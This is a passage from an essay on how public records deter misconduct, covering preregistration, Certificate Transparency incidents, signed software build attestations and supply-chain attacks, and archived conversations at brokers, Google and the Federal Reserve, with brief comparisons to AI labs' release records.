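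The reviewers who did check said that checking rarely made them think worse of the paper. A penalty is therefore unlikely, because reviewers seldom check and seldom act on what they find. The reward for registering doesn't depend on either. On a scale from 0 to 10, the economists rated the credibility of a significant result at 8.59 if the researchers had preregistered the test and 6.99 if they hadn't. The registry marks on-time entries with an orange clock and late ones with a grey clock, but Abrams and colleagues, who knew the registry well, had never noticed the clocks before they began their study.

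Preregistration can reveal departures from a plan when somebody checks the record. In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper reporting that preregistration, large samples and similar practices had made 16 new findings highly replicable. The research team, which included prominent advocates of preregistration, said it had preregistered all its analyses. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected that the project had originally set out to study something else, and that the main analysis was not in the registered plans. In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2023) described opening the project's files and finding two analysis plans, neither of which seemed to cover the main analysis.

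*Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024) reports that the journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" among the concerns. Without the dated files, critics would have found it much harder to challenge the authors' account. But the paper had passed peer review even though the files were available then.

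Journals could ask for a comparison of the registration and the paper before they publish. Imai and colleagues reviewed the policies of leading economics journals and *Nature Human Behaviour* as of March 2025 and found that only two journals told authors how to report deviations from a registration. Software may make the comparison quicker. *RegCheck* (2026) describes a tool for structured, side-by-side comparison, which will help most where the registration is specific enough to check the paper against.

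## Public logs of website certificates

Few reviewers open a preregistration, and many papers are published without one. Websites face a stricter rule, because the main browsers reject a site's certificate, the file used to verify its identity, unless it comes with proof that public append-only logs have accepted it. The browser checks this automatically, but someone still has to notice when an entry is wrong.

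### What one false certificate can do

When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends a certificate that links the bank's web address to a cryptographic key. The browser uses the key to make sure its encrypted connection is to the certificate's holder, but the key doesn't show whether that holder is the bank. For that, the browser relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that is supposed to check who controls the web address before signing the certificate. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept.

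Any authority on the list can generally sign a certificate for any website. An attacker could therefore get a certificate for Google from a careless authority that Google has never dealt with. If the attacker can also intercept someone's internet traffic, as a government often can, they can pose as Google and collect that person's passwords while the browser shows a secure connection.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, found that the intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for Google's sites, which someone posted publicly on 28 August. By then an attacker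 had used it for weeks against about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

DigiNotar's internal logs could not show how many false certificates existed. The company generally kept the logs on the same servers that the intruder had taken over, and investigators found signs of tampering. They identified 531 false certificates but could not rely on a clean log to rule out other activity by the intruder. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

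### From the authority to the browser

In 2011, Google engineers began work on Certificate Transparency, a public record that an intruder at one certificate authority couldn't erase. It lets the owner of a website find out if an authority has signed a false certificate for the site, though it doesn't stop the authority from signing one.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version, called a pre-certificate, to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the certificate within a set period. The authority puts these timestamps into the finished certificate. When someone visits the site, the browser checks that enough logs have signed, and shows a warning page if they haven't. Programs called monitors read the new entries and alert website owners to certificates in their name. Programs called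 auditors use the Merkle tree proofs described earlier to check that the logs have added certificates on time and removed nothing.

The record is nearly complete because most browsers reject a certificate that isn't in the logs, whether it was issued by an authority or by an intruder like the one at DigiNotar. The AI team with five evaluation runs, by contrast, could leave four of them out of its file and still release the model. *SoK* (2023), a survey of systems based on public logs, adds that requiring several logs makes it harder for an authority to collude with one of them. An attacker can still use a logged certificate until somebody spots it.

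Browsers introduced the logging requirement gradually because a sudden change would have risked breaking large numbers of websites, according to Stark, Sleevi and colleagues in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*. Chrome began in January 2015 with extended validation certificates, for which the certificate authority also checks the legal identity of the organisation behind the site. It extended the rule to all newly issued certificates from 30 April 2018. Chrome and Safari, which together have more than 90 percent of the browser market, now accept only certificates that are in several logs, according to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024).

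### Symantec's test certificates

The first stage of the rule soon exposed a mistake by one of the largest authorities. On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued an extended validation pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google found it in the logs. Symantec said it came from an internal test. The pre-certificate was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to think it had put users at risk.

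Symantec then looked for similar cases and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the website owners' knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google staff found several more with a few minutes' work in the logs. After a second search, Symantec reported another 164 certificates for 76 web addresses and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. So the logs directly exposed only a small part of the problem. They were more useful for showing that Symantec's first count was wrong, which an outsider could not have shown from the company's private records.

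Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, almost two years before the rule applied to other authorities. Symantec dismissed three employees. But it issued six more improper test certificates in March 2016, according to *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of the company's failures compiled by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched the public logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities, many with telltale words such as "test" in their details. Symantec's statement *Issue T* traces 127 of them to the company's own systems. CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to approve certificates on its behalf, was responsible for all 127.

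The logs could show that these certificates existed, but not why they had been issued. Mozilla and others learned that by questioning Symantec in the public investigation that followed. CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software. Symantec had logs of these overrides but no process for reviewing them. It relied instead on audits of its partners, and had not noticed that CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money. Another partner had used an unlicensed auditor. Mozilla's list also includes problems unrelated to the public logs, some of which Symantec or its auditors had reported years earlier without serious consequences.

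Google said in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) that the incident was part of a pattern that had caused it to lose confidence in Symantec. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018, and Google planned for it to reject all certificates from Symantec's old systems that October. Firefox took similar steps. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, rather than build new systems. The full penalty took 21 months from Ayer's discovery because browser makers wanted to give websites time to replace their certificates.

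### How Entrust lost Chrome's trust

The next major case began in March 2024 with a much smaller fault. Ryan Dickson, who worked on Chrome's rules for certificate authorities but wrote in a personal capacity, told one authority, Entrust, that some of its extended validation certificates lacked a required web link to its policies. Entrust confirmed the fault within a day. The rules required it to stop issuing such certificates and to revoke the existing ones within five days.

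Entrust did neither at first. Writing for the company in the public incident report, *Entrust*, van Brouwershaven (2024) argued that the missing link harmed nobody and that replacing more than 24,000 certificates would burden thousands of customers, including banks and governments. Entrust proposed changing the rule instead. Other participants used the public logs to confirm that it was still issuing faulty certificates, and one posted the names of affected customers. They also asked why Entrust couldn't replace 24,000 certificates when other authorities had revoked 2.7 million in five days. Entrust eventually relented, but by 1 May it had revoked only about 55 percent of the 26,668 affected certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*.

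The logs made the faulty certificates easy to find and count, but the case against Entrust came mostly from incident reports. Authorities have to publish a report when they break the rules, and anyone can question them in it. These reports are closer to decision records than the log entries are, because in them an authority explains what it decided, when and why. Mozilla considered the incidents relatively minor at first and thought Entrust's response had made them much worse. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), which announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises in such reports.

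Candour did not ruin Entrust's standing, though other authorities might draw that lesson and admit less. Several entries on Mozilla's list concern reports that Entrust filed late or left incomplete, and it could hardly have hidden the certificates themselves. An AI lab that frankly described a doubtful release would have less protection, because outsiders couldn't check whether a rival's account was less frank.

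The logs also helped Google enforce its decision. Chrome set a cut-off of 11 November 2024 and continued to accept Entrust certificates from before that date, which would have given a dishonest authority a reason to backdate new ones. According to the PKI Consortium, an industry group, the Chinese authority WoSign had previously backdated certificates to get around a deadline for retiring an old hash function. Chrome therefore applied the cut-off to the timestamps signed by the logs rather than the date Entrust wrote on the certificate, an independent check that Deloitte Canada's audit software lacked.

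### Error rates before and after the rule

The best measurements of errors come from *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, by Kumar, Wang and colleagues. They wrote a program, ZLint, that tests certificates against the industry's technical rules, and ran it on a large collection of certificates that browsers trusted. They found that errors had fallen drastically since 2012. APNIC's *Analyzing the certificate ecosystem using CT logs* (2018) also found clear signs that certificate authorities were becoming more rigorous.

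This improvement came too early to be an effect of the general logging rule. Kumar and colleagues' results run to 2017, and APNIC published its article two weeks after the rule took effect. The logs could still have contributed, because they already existed and Chrome had begun to require them for some certificates. But the industry was also tightening its technical rules, and certificate authorities were adopting software to check their work. Apparently no study compares error rates before and after April 2018.

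Such a study would also need a better measure. ZLint checks whether an authority has filled in a certificate correctly, so a thief's certificate for google.com could pass. It also detects only the mistakes in how a certificate is filled in that it has been programmed to check for. Entrust was already using ZLint when it issued its faulty certificates, and the program missed the missing link. A count of known false certificates would also be unreliable, since it could rise after 2018 simply because more of them had become visible.

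The individual cases are therefore the main evidence on whether public logging makes authorities more careful, and they are not encouraging. Symantec's staff and its partner kept issuing improper test certificates after the 2015 scandal. Deterrence may work poorly here because the people involved thought they were running tests, not doing something they might be punished for. It could work better on authorities that would otherwise deliberately sign false certificates, but certificates that an authority decides not to sign don't appear in the logs.

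### The 1.1.1.1 certificates

Another authority's tests went unnoticed in the public logs for much longer. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the numerical address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up website addresses. An attacker who posed as this service and intercepted its traffic could see which sites people looked up and send them to the wrong ones.

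Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina revoked five within about half an hour and another four within six weeks. The remaining three stayed valid until 4 September 2025, one of them for more than three months. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. It also said it had destroyed the private keys, which Cloudflare could not verify. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

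Cloudflare acted more than eighteen months after the first certificate was issued, even though it runs public logs and sells a service that warns customers about unauthorised certificates. Its own monitoring failed in three ways. It did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare also received too many alerts for its staff to review by hand, and had not built good enough filters. Because of the noise, it had left alerts switched off for some of its own web addresses.

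Outsiders noticed the certificates first. Someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Two people then reported them through Cloudflare's programme for security flaws, where staff misjudged both reports. On 3 September, a message to a public mailing list reached the right team. Almost all of the delay came before that team read the message. Microsoft moved to block the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning, less than twenty hours after the team picked up the message.

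Cloudflare was also lucky that the certificates had been logged at all. Most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require proof of logging, so the certificates would have worked there even if Fina had kept them out of the logs. Microsoft's products trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina system involved. Few people had much reason to monitor such a small authority, even though Windows users depended on it as much as on a large one.

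A website owner who hires a monitor to read the logs may not know whether it is doing its job. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposes a system of receipts that would let an owner who discovers a false certificate test whether the monitor was at fault for raising no alarm. Owners could also use several monitors to check one another.

### Conditions that other records lack

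Certificate Transparency comes closer than any of the earlier cases to satisfying all three factors in the deterrence model. Certificates must be logged to pass the browser check, so nearly every certificate meant for the public web is recorded. Anyone can read the logs, so Ayer could investigate Symantec without its permission. And a few browser makers can end a certificate authority's business by removing it from their lists of trusted authorities.

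Google makes the dominant browser but also runs a certificate authority, so it competes with the companies it can exclude. The public incident reports at least let outsiders judge Google's reasons for excluding a company, and other browser makers joined the action against Symantec.

Website owners also know whether they asked for a certificate, so a single log entry can be enough to prove that something is wrong. An outsider who reads in an AI lab's log that the head of safety approved a release has no such knowledge to check the entry against. The model will also run just as well if the lab never logs the approval.

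## Signed records of how software was built

Most software runs just as well without a record of how it was made. In the past few years, companies and volunteer developers have begun attaching such records to their releases because attackers had learned to insert malicious code at a stage where hardly anyone looks for it.

### Code that reviewers never see

Programmers write source code, which other people can read, and a build process turns it into the files that users install, for example by translating it into machine instructions or bundling it with other code. Careful teams review the source but rarely the built files, so an attacker who changes the program during or after the build avoids the review.

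In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders took over the build system of a company that sold network software to many US government agencies. They inserted their code into the product during each build. The company then signed the product as usual, and SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments* points out that the signature was valid. An ordinary signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not what went into it.

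A build record links the released file to one exact version of the source. If the link is sound, an attacker has to put the malicious code into the source, where reviewers may notice it. The designers of these records therefore want to displace attacks from a stage that few people watch to one that more people watch.

### Statements, levels and short-lived keys

The record is an attestation, a signed statement that someone or something produced a file in a stated way. The *Statement layer specification* from in-toto defines a common format with two parts, a subject, which gives the file's hash, and a predicate, which contains a claim about the file. Software matches the subject by hash alone, so renaming the file doesn't affect the match.

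How far to trust a claim about how software was built depends on who wrote it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, describes three levels for builds on its *Build* page.

| Level | Requirement | What it takes to fake the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A record of the build exists, perhaps unsigned | Almost nothing |
| 2 | A hosted build service writes and signs the record | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
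| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | A security flaw that most attackers could not exploit |

According to the same page, Level 2 deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. This makes sense, because a developer can claim that they put the wrong source version in an unsigned record by mistake, but can't claim that they attacked the signing service by mistake. Still, the auditors at Deloitte Canada deliberately changed their computer clocks, and nobody seems to have measured whether Level 2 deters employees.

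Signing used to require developers to keep a private key for years, during which it could be stolen. Sigstore, a free public service, replaces it with a key that exists only for one signature. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains the steps for a build on GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their source code. GitHub gives the build job a token that proves which job it is. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the token to Sigstore, which returns a short-lived certificate linking the public key to the job. The job signs its attestation and deletes the private key. The attestation goes into Sigstore's public log, which is append-only, like the logs of website certificates.

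GitHub introduced this system in April 2023 for npm, its registry where programmers download packages of JavaScript code. npm checks the signature and the identity in the certificate before it accepts the release. GitHub restricts these records to public packages built from public source code (GitHub, 2023).

### One attestation, field by field

GitHub's announcement includes the attestation for version 1.2.0 of the sigstore package. The attestation uses an older version of the SLSA format and has these main fields.

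| Field | Content | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject, name | sigstore 1.2.0 | The package and version |
| Subject, digest | 16bf7e5b… | The hash of the released file |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance 0.2 | The format of the claim |
| Builder | GitHub Actions runner | The service that ran the build |
| Source, address | sigstore-js, main branch | Where the source code came from |
| Source, digest | 5b8c0801… | The exact version of the source |
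| Entry point | release.yml | The file with the build instructions |
| Event | push | What started the build, here new code arriving |
| Run and attempt | 4503589496, attempt 1 | The build job, and which try this was |
| Materials | sigstore-js, 5b8c0801… | The inputs to the build |

To check the package, a user computes the hash of the downloaded file, compares it with the hash in the attestation's subject and verifies the signature. The user must also check that the builder and the source are the ones they expect, because an attacker can get a valid attestation for a malicious file built from the attacker's own source. The current SLSA format lists the values that people outside the build service can set, which users must check, separately from those the service sets.

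The build service fills in these fields while the job runs, so the developer can't edit them afterwards. It also records the attempt number, which the AI evaluation team left out when it filed the best of its five runs. But the counter covers only repeats of the same job, so a developer who starts a new job gets "attempt 1" again.

This attestation isn't a decision record, because it doesn't give a reason for releasing the package or show whether anyone reviewed the code. SLSA's latest version adds a separate set of levels for source code. An attestation under these levels can show that a project required reviews and that a change met the requirement, but not what the reviewer thought of the change.

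### Many signatures and few checks

*New SLSA++ Survey Reveals Real-World Developer Approaches to Software Supply Chain Security* reports a survey that Wheeler, Meyers and colleagues ran in 2022, before npm offered attestations. More than half of the nearly 170 respondents said they always used a central build service, but only 25 percent said their team always signed what it built. People who considered a practice helpful were more likely to work in organisations that used it, but how difficult the practice was had no significant relationship with whether it was used. The survey can't show whether people adopt practices because they find them helpful or come to find them helpful after using them.

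Attestations are still rare across whole registries. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, studied npm and the main registries for Python, Rust and Ruby. The share of packages with an attestation for their latest release ranged from 2.0 to 6.6 percent across the registries. Attestations are much more common among active projects. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years and found build records for 43 percent of those on npm and 40 percent of those on the Python registry.

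It is hard to tell how much of this reflects greater care. npm now offers "trusted publishing", which lets the build job publish a package without a stored password or token. Projects that use it get an attestation automatically, according to npm documentation quoted by philna.sh (2026). Some developers may therefore produce attestations only because they wanted an easier way to publish.

Far fewer people verify signatures than make them. Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 security specialists from 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*.

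| What the team might sign or verify | Interviewees whose teams sign or require signatures | Interviewees whose teams verify them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code changes by their own staff | 14 | 3 |
| Code changes by outside contributors | 4 | 0 |
| Output of the build | 14 | 2 |
| Final product | 18 | Left to customers |

Only three of the 18 interviewees reported verifying signatures on code they took from others. One, whose team signs its code changes, said, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." Four described signing as mainly a way to meet a formal requirement. Experiencing an attack didn't seem to help either, since none of the four interviewees who had done so reported a change in how their organisation signed software.

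Many of these people work in software security, and some were recruited through the contacts of a researcher who contributes to a signing tool, so verification is probably even rarer among ordinary developers.

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, by Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, examined Sigstore's usability through 17 interviews. It found that Sigstore had made keys easier to manage, but privacy concerns and the work of fitting it into existing systems still held back adoption. Its participant list matches the earlier study's almost line by line in job and years of experience, so the two studies probably share most of their interviews. It therefore adds little independent evidence on how widely people sign or verify.

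On npm, a green check mark on a package's web page means the package has a build record. Users must run a separate command to verify the records of the packages they have installed, as npm's *Viewing package provenance* explains. There seems to be no public count of how many do so. Browsers check for proof of logging every time someone visits a website, but npm normally installs a package whether or not it has a build record.

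### The axios releases

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a very popular package for sending requests over the internet. Solar Designer (2026) posted excerpts from the lead maintainer's account of the attack to a security mailing list. Someone posing as the founder of a real company spent about two weeks winning the maintainer's trust, then persuaded them to install malware during a fake video meeting, which gave the attacker the credentials to publish on npm.

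The malicious versions were available for up to three hours. People posted warnings on the project's GitHub page within about 40 minutes of the first release, but the attacker used the maintainer's hijacked account to delete them. Another maintainer raised the alarm and contacted npm. According to Datadog Security Labs, that person had fewer permissions than the hijacked account and could not revoke its access.

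SignPath, which sells signing tools, presents the axios attack as a case where the evidence existed but users did not routinely check it. That is right for the main release series. TrendAI reports that every legitimate version in that series came through the project's automated build and trusted publishing, so a version from a stolen account would have stood out. But the attacker also published version 0.30.4 in an older series, where a missing build record was not unusual. Santos-Grueiro found that the maintainers' own previous release in that series, 0.30.3, named the same personal account.

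The project's old publishing method also remained available alongside the safer one. A stolen long-lived token was enough to publish in both series, according to VentureBeat (2026). In terms of the deterrence model, the attacker used a channel that the build record did not cover, and most users would not have noticed the gap.

### What automatic checking would have caught

Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has had an optional rule that blocks a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub projects that use the rule, a tiny fraction of those that depend on npm. The rule compares a new release with all earlier ones, including those in other version series, so it should have stopped both malicious versions of axios.

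pnpm's rule is weaker against other attacks. It works only if an earlier release had an attestation or came through trusted publishing, and only 17.5 percent of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware had such a release. In a reconstruction of 12 attacks, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding their own evidence, because pnpm ranks the kind of evidence and does not compare the identity behind it.

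Checking the signer's identity creates a different problem, which is too many alerts. Requiring exactly the same signer as before would raise an alert for 75.8 percent of packages with at least two releases signed in this way, largely because the certificate also includes the branch or version of the source. Users who get that many alerts will probably stop reading them, as Cloudflare's staff did with certificate alerts.

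Even pnpm's looser rule blocks legitimate software. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. In 14 of those cases, the cause was a single security fix, semver 6.3.1, which a maintainer had published by hand in an older series. Comparing releases only within their own series would allow that fix, but it would also allow axios 0.30.4.

Refusing every release less than a day old did better than any of these comparisons. It would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks without using any build record. A delay relies on someone else discovering the attack in the meantime, and it also holds up urgent security fixes, but an attacker can't easily get around it by adding more evidence.

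### Valid attestations on malicious packages

Six weeks after the axios attack, another attacker produced malicious packages with genuine attestations. On 11 May 2026, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware then spread to more than 170 packages. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies hit through TanStack.

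The attacker had put malicious code into storage shared by several of the project's build jobs. When the real release job used that storage, the code ran inside the job, took the job's temporary identity token and published the packages. Their attestations named the right builder, source and build instructions, so a user who checked every field would have found nothing wrong. SLSA (2026) explains that the record was accurate, but the build was not what the developers had intended.

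These packages had reached SLSA's Level 2, which is all that npm's built-in attestations provide, not Level 3 as some reports said. Level 3 requires a build service to prevent jobs from tampering with each other's stored files and from accessing signing credentials. Either protection would have blocked this attack. The SLSA project has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is sound for this method of attack. Level 3 would not help if the attacker got malicious code into the source itself.

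A different record showed that both build jobs that published the malicious packages had failed. They failed because a test caught a problem, but the packages were already out by then. An alert for any release from a failed job could have revealed the attack within minutes, but ordinary tools for checking attestations don't check whether the job succeeded.

The TanStack case alone can't establish that attackers moved into the build system because attestations had made stolen passwords less useful. The axios attacker had just used a stolen account very effectively, and the TanStack attacker may have found a weak build system first.

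An independent rebuild can catch what an attestation misses, because a clean build from the same source won't contain code that entered through someone else's build system. Solarin and colleagues tested how practical this is on 34,005 packages. Depending on the registry, about 53 to 87 percent of the rebuilds they completed matched the published package, even when they ignored differences in files that don't affect how the program runs. The main obstacle was finding the exact source version. Many mismatches came from innocent causes, such as a different version of a build tool, so for now a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack.

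Attestations made packages easier to rebuild, but Solarin and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the working habits of the projects that adopt them rather than to the information in the record. Comparisons of registered and unregistered clinical trials have the same selection problem.

### A trusted maintainer at XZ Utils

Adventures in Nodeland, a software newsletter, argues that a second maintainer should have to sign off on each release of the most popular packages, and that this would have stopped the axios attack. It probably would have, but many packages have only one maintainer, and the attacker at XZ Utils was the project's second maintainer.

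XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work and gained the right to publish releases. In early 2024 this person released two versions with a hidden backdoor, a way to take control of other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 while investigating why logins had slowed slightly. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new versions.

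The attacker signed the releases with their own key, so the signatures were genuine. A build attestation might have made the attack harder, because one necessary piece of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source. If users had insisted on files built from that source by a hosted service, the attacker would have had to add this piece to the public source. But the rest of the backdoor was already there, disguised as test data, and no reviewer had noticed it.

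The SLSA specification acknowledges this limit and does not cover organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. It can help expose their code when the source is public, but it offers no solution when the source is closed. An AI company that trains a model with private code and data presents much the same problem, because outsiders could verify which version of the code produced the model without being able to judge that code.

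### Attestations for the US government

The US government asked company executives, not build services, to make the attestation. After the SolarWinds attack, a 2021 executive order called for stronger software security. In September 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain a statement from each software supplier that it followed secure development practices. The standard form, published in March 2024, required a signature from the chief executive or someone else with authority to bind the company. It covered the supplier's general practices, not the build of a particular release, and agencies mostly had to trust the supplier's statement.

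One specialist told Kalu, Singla and colleagues that a senior executive has to attest that their company's software is what the company says it is, and could be sued personally if that is wrong. The specialist said this made signing a very high priority. Such pressure to sign was unusual. Of the nine interviewees who said that standards and regulations had influenced other security practices, such as listing a product's components, only two linked them to signing.

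In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement, which it considered burdensome and unproven, and let each agency decide whether to keep asking for the form. Agencies were not required to collect the statements for all their software until September 2024. No study seems to have measured whether suppliers' practices improved in the sixteen months before the withdrawal.

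## Recorded conversations at brokers, Google and the Federal Reserve

A supplier's signed statement or a build record gives the outcome of a decision. People usually argue about the decision first in meetings and messages, where they mention doubts that never reach the final document. Keeping those conversations gives investigators much more evidence, but staff may start to speak differently or move their discussions elsewhere.

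### What US brokers have to keep

US brokers must keep many of their staff's business messages and produce them when the SEC asks. The SEC has described the records it requires as "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with securities law, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. From 1997, brokers that kept records electronically had to use "write once, read many" (WORM) storage, which the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* compares to burning a CD.

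WORM storage is stricter than a hash chain, because it prevents changes instead of exposing them. It also works badly with the constantly updated systems many brokers use. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. According to Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022), a broker may use a system that allows changes if it can re-create the original of any record that is altered, overwritten or erased. Brokers had to comply by 3 May 2023 (Hedge Fund Law Report, *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*). The alternative resembles India's edit log for company accounts.

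Staff at many firms also discussed business in personal texts and on apps such as WhatsApp, and the firms' archives never received those messages. The SEC brought its first case of this kind in 2021, then extended its enforcement from large Wall Street brokers to investment advisers.

| Settlements | Firms | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before February 2024 | More than 40 | $1.5 billion |
| February 2024 | 16 | $81 million |
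| August 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million |
| September 2024 | 12 | $88.2 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63 million |

The first two rows come from the magazine Financial Advisor and the others from PLANADVISER, InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* (2024) and Global Relay's *New year, same SEC as 12 firms hit with $63 million*. The rows add up to more than 100 firms and about $2.1 billion in penalties, excluding those from other regulators.

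The firms paid these large sums for failing to keep messages, whatever the messages said, so the settlements don't show how many people were hiding something and how many just found their own phones more convenient. BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Nets 26 More Settlements* (2024) notes that the people with missing messages included senior managers, and that the firms had poor systems, or none, for checking whether staff obeyed the ban on unapproved channels. So everyone, including the managers who were supposed to enforce the ban, probably thought a penalty was very unlikely.

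The SEC also reduced penalties for firms that reported themselves. In August 2024 the penalties ranged from $400,000 to $50 million, and three firms that had reported themselves paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million, according to National Law Review's *The SEC Is Not Done Bringing Enforcement Actions for Off-Channel Communications* (2024). The following month Qatalyst Partners, which had also reported itself, paid no penalty. Lower penalties give firms a reason to look for missing messages, which outsiders can hardly find because the archive never held them.

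Sanjay Wadhwa, a senior SEC enforcement official, said the best measure of the campaign's success was how it had "changed industry behavior", and pointed to firms that were improving their policies. But policies are easier to count than messages on private phones, and nobody seems to have measured whether those messages became rarer. *16 firms agree to settle charges for off-channel comms recordkeeping lapses*, from Global Relay, which sells archiving services, mentions one of the more promising responses, an approved texting platform for staff. Such a platform removes the excuse of convenience, as a simple way to record a late sign-off might have done at Deloitte Canada, but it won't help with someone who wants to avoid a record.

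### Google's deleted chats

Google does not have to archive its staff's messages as a broker does, but US law requires a company that expects a lawsuit to keep evidence that may be relevant to it. The US Justice Department said in a filing for its own antitrust case against Google that the company's internal chat system permanently deleted chats after 24 hours if their "history" setting was off. With history on, the system generally kept them for 30 days to 18 months. The setting was off by default for all two-person chats, so employees had to turn it on for each one they needed to preserve.

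Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google on antitrust grounds over its Android app store. After a hearing on missing chats, Judge James Donato found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant business communications. In a later order, the federal court for the Northern District of California (2024) added that the trial had produced even more troubling evidence. Employees across the company, including the chief executive, understood that they should discuss sensitive topics in ways that avoided preservation, and had improperly claimed legal privilege to keep communications secret.

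Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. An employee can try to exploit this by copying a lawyer into an ordinary business discussion and marking it "privileged", even if nobody wants the lawyer's advice. Deleting a chat reduces the first factor in the deterrence model, the share of conduct that a record captures. A false claim of privilege affects the second factor, because the message survives but the other side may never read it. A hash would not prevent this, so an AI lab could keep a perfect archive of its internal safety disputes and still withhold much of it.

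The penalty for the deleted chats was a jury instruction in December 2023. According to TheBlaze, Judge Donato told jurors they had seen evidence that Google deleted chats to keep them out of litigation, and that they "may infer" the missing messages would have hurt its case. The instruction left that choice to the jurors, though some reports said the judge told them to assume it. The jury deliberated for less than four hours and found for Epic on all counts, according to Legal Dive. It had also heard a month of other evidence, so the verdict doesn't show how much the instruction mattered.

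The same remedy may hurt Google more in other cases. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* describes how, in May 2025, the plaintiffs in a group of New York lawsuits over online advertising asked for permission to seek a similar inference. They alleged that Google had encouraged employees to use self-deleting chats even when those employees had been told to keep evidence, and that it had a policy of mislabelling sensitive information as privileged.

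An adverse inference follows the same logic as treating an unopened commitment as a failure. It counts a missing record against the company, which can then no longer assume that deletion is safe. But a court has to know that the record once existed. The New York plaintiffs could point to surviving evidence of employees discussing what to say where, and to a system that deleted chats on a schedule. When two people settle a question in a corridor, there is no such evidence to point to.

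### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

In both cases, most of the unrecorded conversations are gone, so nobody can compare them with the recorded ones. The US Federal Reserve's records allow that comparison by accident. The Fed's rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), meets eight times a year and has up to 19 members: seven governors in Washington, including the chair, and the presidents of the twelve regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members thought no other record survived once the minutes were out. Staff did record over the tapes, but they first typed an almost word-for-word transcript and kept a copy.

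Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had warned Congress that publishing such records would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, although members had largely expected this since late 1993. Researchers can therefore read what the same people said before and after they knew outsiders would see it.

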